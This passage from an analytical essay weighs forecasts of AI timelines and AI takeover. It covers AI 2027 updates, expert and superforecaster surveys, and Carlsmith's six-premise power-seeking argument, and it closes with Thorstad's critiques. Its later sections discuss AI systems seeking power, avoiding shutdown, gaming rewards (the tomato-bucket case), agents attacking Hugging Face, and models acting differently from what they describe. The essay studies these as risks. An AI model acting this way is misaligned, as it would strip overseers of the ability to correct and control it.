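| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates had moved later by December 2025, and the group's grading of its own scenario suggests why. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up software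 research in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was close to the scenario's starting level.

The 65% depends on how the two authors combined their results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the median prediction ran at 84%. A single entry can also vary depending on the baseline. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph it had published, which contained an error. A critic quoted at Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data-centre construction account for most of the 65%, while the speed-up of research, which drives the whole scenario, was at 17% of the prediction. The authors' side replied that company revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Both points are fair, but revenue is a better guide to how useful customers find AI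 than to whether AI accelerates research.

By July 2026, newer data had raised the grade to about 75%, and the forecasts were getting shorter again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, attributes the shorter forecasts partly to METR's revised tasks and new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he expected an Automated Coder to need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower horizon brings his forecast forward by about six months, based on his judgement of a model rather than a measured trend.

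In August the group reduced its reliance on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. The group added two other measures, AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, assumed the gain above 1 would double every five months, and expected an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

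The forecast date for the Automated Coder depends heavily on how much AI currently helps programmers, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. With the other inputs unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 puts the Automated Coder in 2030, and an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027.

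The full model, which includes feedback, gave similar dates with all three measures. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all three results depend on the rest of the model and on the judgement of the same few people, though Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging. Lifland reported a wide 80% interval for the Automated Coder, from June 2027 to October 2070.

METR's assessment then changed the forecasts within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which put the company five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They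 gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods. A simple extrapolation of research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the speed-up that staff report gave mid-2028. The group also kept only the simulated futures from its August model that matched a speed-up of 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027.

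That last method deserves the most caution. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be right and the event rare, or the model may be wrong. Filtering the simulations assumes the model is right. The group looked for errors in the model and came to no firm conclusion. It also used 1.7 as the condition, although METR's range for overall acceleration goes as low as 1.3, and AI would account for only part of that.

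Mowshowitz, who broadly agrees with the direction of the change, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability of somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Lifland's median had moved by about three years in three months. Kokotajlo's dates had drifted from 2027 towards 2030 and back in about two years, although they referred to slightly different events. Changes this large suggest that a reader should treat any single median as uncertain by several years. They do not discredit the forecasters, who published their reasons each time.

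### What the dates refer to

A Superhuman AI Researcher is a capability, defined by whom a company would prefer to employ. Mowshowitz points out in thezvi that people use "timelines" for very different events. They may mean the arrival of a particular ability, AI taking over AI research, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, or everyone's death. Trends in time horizons, coding uplift and benchmark scores bear on the first two.

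Lifland wrote in a comment on his own update that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. None of the group's extrapolations produces that figure, which also depends on beliefs about what AI systems would want, how well companies could contain them and how governments would respond. The OpenAI employee roon called such statements confusing, because some people use "no longer in control" to mean extinction and others to mean something closer to gradual disempowerment.

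If a Superhuman AI Researcher appeared at one company on 1 July 2027, people would still set national budgets, command armies and own the data centres the next day. Whether and how quickly AI systems gained lasting authority over these things would depend on elections, laws, the supply of chips and robots, and the systems' aims, none of which METR's tasks measure.

The November dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters call for a pause across the industry. If governments took that advice, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive years after 2027 without showing that the forecast was wrong. The change in its forecast date from 2030 to 2027 is therefore a good reason to bring forward the earliest plausible date for machine succession, but not to move the expected date by the same three years.

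## How far to trust expert forecasts

There is no trend to extrapolate from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI systems that command armies, so any estimate for that step has to rely on people's judgement. Researchers have collected such judgements from thousands of experts, and the answers differ enormously, partly because the experts disagree and partly because they answered different questions.

### What AI researchers expect

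In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences answered the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). One question was about when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a smaller 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

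The wording of a question could move the date by more than those 13 years. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they are about 70 years apart, and the team does not know why. One possible reason is that respondents answered the second question only after thinking about particular jobs, including the one they expected machines to take over last.

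The forecasts also depended on whether respondents gave years or probabilities. Half of them named the year by which the event would have a given probability, and their answers put the date by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks 17 years away. The others gave a probability for each of several years, and their answers put the same date 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

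Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Between 38% and 51% of all respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median respondent gave Good's argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. Yet the median chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of matching them was only 10%.

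These results are now out of date. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the series, surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% dates had moved to 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, had risen from 5% to 10%. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

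The respondents disagree about the number but largely agree that the danger is not negligible, since about three quarters of them gave a chance of at least 1%. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes instead that the field cannot agree on anything, pointing out that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

People also misdescribe the forecast event when they quote the number. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, described the median as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). But a respondent who saw a 10% chance of AI ruling over billions of living people could have given the same answer.

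### Specialists and superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but few of them have a record of accurate predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate. The others were superforecasters, people who had repeatedly predicted world events with unusual accuracy. Participants had several months to try to persuade each other.

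About 30 AI specialists and 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI, and their medians stayed far apart.

| Event by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists' estimate for near-extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. The gap was similar for human extinction by 2100 from all causes, including pandemics and nuclear war. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. The organisers had shown participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. This may have drawn some answers towards 5%, though the superforecasters' answers were far below it.

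*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a later study in which the institute chose people for their opposing views. The gap was even wider, with 20% on one side and 0.12% on the other.

### The current panel

The institute's newest work, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions roughly once a month. The experts include computer scientists and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

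The panel answered its main questions on catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. If AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work, the median expert puts the chance at 10%. An automated AI researcher in 2027 would not by itself meet this second condition, which also requires skill at physical work such as repairing a roof.

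These numbers are easy to confuse with others that use a lower threshold for disaster.

| Who answered | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | by 2050 | 62% |
| 272 experts surveyed by MIT | One type of AI risk causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | by 2030 | above 10% for 18 of 24 types |
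| AI Impacts' respondents | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | 10% |
| Institute's experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | by 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on progress |

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the MIT study counts an expensive cyberattack as a catastrophe. The institute's last question requires more than 800 million deaths. No row describes machine succession. AI Impacts comes closest, but it combines disempowerment with extinction, so nobody can tell how much of the 10% belongs to each.

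The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers an earlier round of forecasts about dates, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI means an affordable system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs. If it does come, the median date is 2050. These answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so quoting "AGI by 2050" as the experts' forecast overstates their confidence.

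The AGI question also asks panellists to predict a vote. Their answers can be mistaken for probabilities, but someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will call progress rapid is not giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The institute corrected its first report after critics found an error of this type, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records.

In the same round, experts compared AI's likely effect by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans, the highest level on the scale. Machine succession by 2040 would surely belong at that level, but so might some much better outcomes. If the experts saw it that way, the average probability they gave to succession by 2040 was below 11%. Their forecasts had moved up the scale only slightly since the summer of 2025.

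Many experts also expect great benefits. In the spring round, 57.5% predicted a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The round after the one on catastrophe raised the possibility of a ten-year jump in life expectancy, according to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. An expert can, without contradiction, expect AI to do a lot of good and still see a 10% chance of disaster.

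### Forecasts that events have settled

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual results a 7% to 20% chance, and specialists a 21% to 44% chance.

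Both groups had therefore underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. But both were far too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

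The current panel has made the same mistake. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The AI researchers did even worse on mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, 28 years before that date. Todd was more optimistic than most, but gave such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

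Todd finds that company leaders forecast better than their reputation suggests. Events they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027* also did well, since Lifland and colleagues estimate that real progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted. Most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve but correctly expected little effect on total output or employment by now. Economic effects are closer than abilities to the question of who holds power.

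Earlier forecasters erred in the opposite direction. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but by 1985 they were not. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec expected person-sized robots by 2010 that could dust, deliver parcels and take out the rubbish. By then some households had small robot vacuum cleaners, but nothing that could do such a range of chores.

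Some recent predictions were also too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks the most prominent public claims. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025. AI was writing that share of the code at Amodei's own company by September 2026. Five famous claims are too few to establish a success rate, and people tend to remember claims for their boldness.

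This record doesn't support a fixed correction to expert forecasts. Someone who added thirty years to every date because Simon's was too early would have been badly wrong about the Olympiad. The errors since 2022 are a good reason to expect AI to pass more benchmarks sooner than surveys predict, but they don't show whether a human institution will give up control.

### Why a good record may not carry over

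The institute found almost no relationship, for any of the risks, between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and the chances they gave of long-term catastrophe. The specialists were closer to the truth about the Olympiad, but that does not make their 3% estimate for extinction better than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

A benchmark question concerns a single curve with many past data points. Machine succession also depends on the aims of AI systems and the reactions of companies and governments, and someone who predicts benchmarks very well can be bad at predicting those. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, but they disagree about what counts as similar to machine succession. Narayanan and Kapoor would look at electricity, while Yudkowsky and Soares would look at the rise of humans over other animals.

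The outcome would not settle who was right either. If humanity is still thriving in 2100, the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, because they gave this a 99.62% chance, as far as AI was concerned, and the specialists gave it 97%. It would take about 112 such centuries, each an independent trial, to favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1. If AI did reduce humanity to a few thousand people, the evidence would favour the specialists by about eight to one.

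AI forecasters have not solved this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, the institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. They have probably improved since, but nobody yet knows how well their skill carries over to unusual questions.

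Forecasts of disaster also contain hidden assumptions about how people will respond. Someone may give a low estimate because they expect governments to step in, and the median expert on the panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. If politicians used such an estimate as a reason to do nothing, it would be too low, because it assumed that governments would act.

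### What Hubinger and Christiano predicted

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", or by about September 2036, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

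Coxon had named an earlier date, writing that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* attributes both periods to Coxon, although they are about six years apart. It also quotes Hubinger's clarification that the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, so his estimate depends on whether it arrives. Someone who accepted his 10% but gave superintelligence only a 50% chance of arriving in time would have to believe that, if it did arrive, it would have a 20% chance of killing everyone.

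Paul Christiano's warning concerns a different event, an AI takeover, which people could survive. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning by November 2029, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). One listener might take "high risk" to mean 15% and another 60%. In a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel around the same time, Christiano described a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Mowshowitz shares much of this concern but considers it unlikely, though a realistic possibility, that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027.

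| Person | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | by about September 2036 | more than 10% |
| Christiano, lecture | AI takeover | by November 2029 | "high risk" |
| Christiano, podcast | AI takeover | 6 to 12 months | "potential" |

The event Christiano describes is closer to machine succession, provided the takeover lasts. Averaging his forecast with Hubinger's would be meaningless, because the events differ and only Hubinger gave a number. Both men know the technology well, and Hubinger has seen unreleased models, but neither has a published record of predicting events of this kind, because none has happened.

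### Motives on both sides

People who build AI may gain from describing it as dangerous, because a machine that could end the world sounds like a valuable product. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the September messages were "PR and marketing" before the companies' stock-market listings. Coxon had already denied that it was a marketing stunt. TVW reports that sceptics also say talk of doom could lead to rules that are too expensive for large companies' smaller competitors to follow.

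The marketing theory may explain a chief executive's speech about awesome powers, but it explains Hubinger's post poorly. He wrote that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one, which a company about to sell shares is unlikely to want published. But Hubinger and Coxon may have other biases. People who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in alignment, and someone who has just given up a job has reason to believe that leaving was necessary.

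Critics also have something to lose. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the fear of an unstoppable takeover overblown and sees centralised control of AI as the greater danger. He has publicly dismissed that fear for years, so changing his mind would be embarrassing. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong, but his mistake does not show that LeCun is wrong about takeover.

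A speaker's motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false. If a smoke alarm salesman tells you that your house has no alarms, you can check. When a claim can't be checked directly, a motive should reduce how much weight the statement gets. To use invented figures, suppose a company would warn of disaster with 80% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it were not. A person who had thought the danger 10% likely should raise that estimate to about 13% after hearing the warning. If an employee would resign in protest with 4% probability if the danger were real and 1% if it were not, the same person should instead move from 10% to about 31% after a resignation, assuming the employee knows something the listener does not. In both cases, the motive limits how far the estimate rises but gives no reason to lower it below 10%.

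In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit describes a motive that has little to do with money, which is the wish to feel like a good person. Most people who develop AI want to think of themselves as good, but most have also heard that AI might destroy humanity. They could relieve that tension by believing that the risk is small, that it is better if responsible people develop it first, or that nobody could stop it anyway. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among those closest to the work, whose forecasts the public takes most seriously.

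This is a plausible account of why belief in inevitability might spread, but Kulveit offers no survey to show that it has, and deliberately leaves aside whether the belief is true. A commenter replied that someone could write much the same analysis of people who fear AI. Kulveit partly agreed and mentioned having notes on the ideology of doom. Fear can also give people a community and an important role, so the argument can't favour either side until someone measures how strong each motive is.

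Unlike other comforting beliefs, the belief that something is inevitable can help make itself true. Kulveit quotes an essay in which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. Coxon describes Anthropic's staff as racing because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. If every company reasons this way, each will carry on and see the others' progress as proof that stopping would have been useless.

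## Putting a probability on the whole claim

A single figure such as Hubinger's "more than 10%" doesn't show which steps in the argument the forecaster doubts. To show them, a forecaster can list the conditions that must all hold and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that all the conditions hold:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

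Suppose someone thinks AI has a 50% chance of becoming able to run a government by 2035. If it does, they think there is a 10% chance that governments will let it, and if governments let it, a 40% chance that nobody can reverse the decision. The probability of all three is 2% (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4). The last two numbers are hard to estimate because they apply to worlds quite unlike today's.

### Carlsmith's six premises

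A leading example of this method is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He estimated the chance that each of six premises would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

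| Premise | Carlsmith's number | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
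| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the third and fifth premises the lowest probabilities. On the third, Carlsmith expects a system's aims to be hard to control, but fifty years is a long time to make progress, and tests should reveal many problems before anyone uses the system. On the fifth, a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the world might well regain control after suffering it.

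The sixth premise is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be, so a forecast of machine succession can leave it out, which gives a probability of 5.4%. The calculation covers only power that AI systems gain against people's wishes. This makes it a forecast of takeover, and its result is too low as an estimate of succession by all three routes together.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, but small increases in the premises' probabilities would double the old one. Raising each 65% to 75%, the 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46%, and leaving the last premise unchanged, gives 10.4%.

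### Small changes in the inputs

The next table changes only the first five premises.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Each is 15 points lower | 1.0% |
| Carlsmith's own numbers | 5.1% |
| The first two are certain | 9.9% |
| Each is 15 points higher | 17% |

Nobody could prove that the third premise deserves 40% rather than 25% or 55%, yet five such changes together can put the result anywhere from 1% to 17%. The result is most sensitive to the premises with low probabilities. Adding ten points to the third premise raises the result by a quarter, while adding ten points to the second raises it by an eighth.

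Progress since 2021 has made the first two premises much more likely, because companies already sell agents that plan and act. But even if both were certain, the total probability would be only about 10%. Anyone whose estimate is far above or below that must disagree with Carlsmith about whether developers can control what AI systems seek, or whether people could stop systems that seek power.

Carlsmith tried low and high inputs and got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Someone who knows only his 5% estimate can't tell whether a rival estimate of 12% reflects a real disagreement or falls within Carlsmith's own uncertainty.

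Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, builds this uncertainty into the calculation. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several factors of ten. For example, suppose three equally believable sets of inputs give risks of 0.1%, 2% and 30%. The middle result is 2%, but the average is 10.7%, because the third set contributes ten points. Bates is right that the average hides how low most of the results are, but someone who finds all three sets equally believable should still act on a 10.7% chance, because the third set might be correct.

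### When multiplication misleads

Yudkowsky argues that estimates built from long chains of conditions tend to be too low, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his three complaints. The first is that people forget to imagine the earlier stages as having happened. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail. If Trump had survived four of them, that would have shown Silver's view of him was wrong, and the fifth stage would have deserved a much higher probability. The second complaint is that people overlook other ways to reach the same result. The third is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages. At 80% per stage, six stages give 26%, twelve give 7% and twenty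 give 1%.

Yudkowsky had also attacked Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors could one day revive a person frozen after death. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, and that businesses use this method successfully to predict what share of people at each step towards a purchase will go on to the next. This defence is only partly convincing, because a business can measure each step on thousands of customers, while nobody has data on how often a trillion-dollar AI disaster leads to permanent disempowerment.

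Carlsmith knew of the problem and cut his argument to three premises as a check. The result was almost the same, at 4.6% (65% × 35% × 20%). The check is weak, though, because he was used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

The opposite error is to think a story more likely because it is detailed. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* compares two predictions about American politics: that Kamala Harris will become the next president, and that Joe Biden will be removed from office and Harris will become president. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it describes only one way for the first to happen. A story in which an AI system blackmails a minister, copies itself abroad and cuts off a city's power is more gripping than the bare claim that AI takes over, but less likely. Five details with an 80% chance each reduce the probability to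 about a third of what it was. The same is true of reassuring stories, such as one in which a small accident frightens governments into a treaty that every country obeys.

A difference in length between two arguments may also matter little. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down opinions about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. If every premise had an independent 90% chance of being true, the average pessimistic argument would have a 54% chance of holding and the average optimistic one 56%. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, and rarely over current facts. A list of conditional probabilities is well suited to locating such disagreements.

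Probabilities are especially easy to combine wrongly when the conditions share a cause. Suppose alignment is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three later steps towards takeover has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall. The chance of all three is 26% (half of 51.2% plus half of 0.8%), because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Multiplying the three 50% chances gives only 12.5%. Dependence can also lower an estimate. A sudden disaster might frighten governments into acting, which would make permanent disempowerment less likely than after damage that built up unnoticed.

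Several routes could lead to succession. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives no probability but argues that every step on every route needs its own evidence. We can't infer much about the overall risk from blocking one route until we have also examined the other routes and the weaknesses they share. Suppose takeover has a 6% chance, gradual disempowerment 5% and handover 3%. The chance of at least one is 14% if no two can happen in the same future, 13.4% if they are independent, and 6% if disempowerment and handover would succeed only in futures where takeover would too.

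### Thorstad on self-improvement

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has criticised two arguments that often lead people to high estimates. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes on the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to expect growth to slow down:

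- Good ideas become harder to find. From 1971 to 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, but their research became 18 times less productive and they had to spend enormously more on it.
- A single step that nobody can speed up is enough to hold back the whole process.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
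- More computing power brings less than proportional gains. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady, linear improvement.

Thorstad also mentions a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth to infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and its growth is slowing.

The usual reply to the first reason is that AI systems can add research effort faster than the problems get harder. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is true for now, but the evidence comes from a single point in the history of AI. Fast growth at one point doesn't show that growth will stay fast while intelligence multiplies a thousandfold. Thorstad raises the same objection against the philosopher David Chalmers, who supported the singularity hypothesis with the example of Alan Turing's early computers.

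Other replies give up the most extreme version of the hypothesis and defend a milder one. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can approach infinity only if the time needed to develop each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero, but it could be faster than exponential even without that. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to affect safety.

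This milder version is enough for Carlsmith's argument. His first premise requires systems that beat the best humans at some important tasks, and he puts less weight on sudden jumps in ability than many others do. Someone who accepts Thorstad's criticism should lower their estimate of the chance of a very fast takeover, but can keep most of Carlsmith's 5%.

### Thorstad on power-seeking

Thorstad's second criticism bears directly on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek it. He separates three claims:

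1. Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
2. Many agents will therefore seek power.
3. They will seek so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

A takeover requires the third claim, which doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To get from the first claim to the third, one has to show that AI systems will care very little about what happens to people.

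Most known examples of systems with wrong goals involve simple programs. One was rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes it could see that needed water, so it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad expects language models to understand instructions better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence that had to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

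That answer is weak evidence, because a model can describe good behaviour and then act differently when it has real tools and a score to improve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had real tools, but their aim was limited, so their behaviour supports Thorstad's second claim much more than his third.

Some researchers have tried to settle the question mathematically. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for a simplified kind of agent, most possible sets of rewards favour keeping options open. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If ten different rewards are assigned to the ten outcomes at random, shutdown has a one-in-ten chance of getting the highest. Otherwise, the agent does better by staying on.

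Thorstad answers that training doesn't shuffle rewards at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the many other crimes he could commit don't make him likely to prefer one of them. He adds that engineers could replace the single shutdown outcome with a large network of harmless outcomes, such as counting sheep, that the agent could never leave. By the same mathematics, most agents would then choose to enter that network. Turner's result is therefore a poor guide to what a trained system will do.

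Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it often predicts little unless we know the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If Tarsney is right, the good behaviour of weak systems is limited evidence about strong ones, because an agent that could gain such power faces a different choice from one that people would stop.

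A reader whom Thorstad has largely convinced might lower the probability of the third premise to 10% and the fourth to 30%, which would reduce Carlsmith's result from 5.1% to 0.6%. These revised probabilities are not Thorstad's own. The two criticisms do little to lower the chance of handover or gradual disempowerment, because both can happen without a machine that seeks power.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

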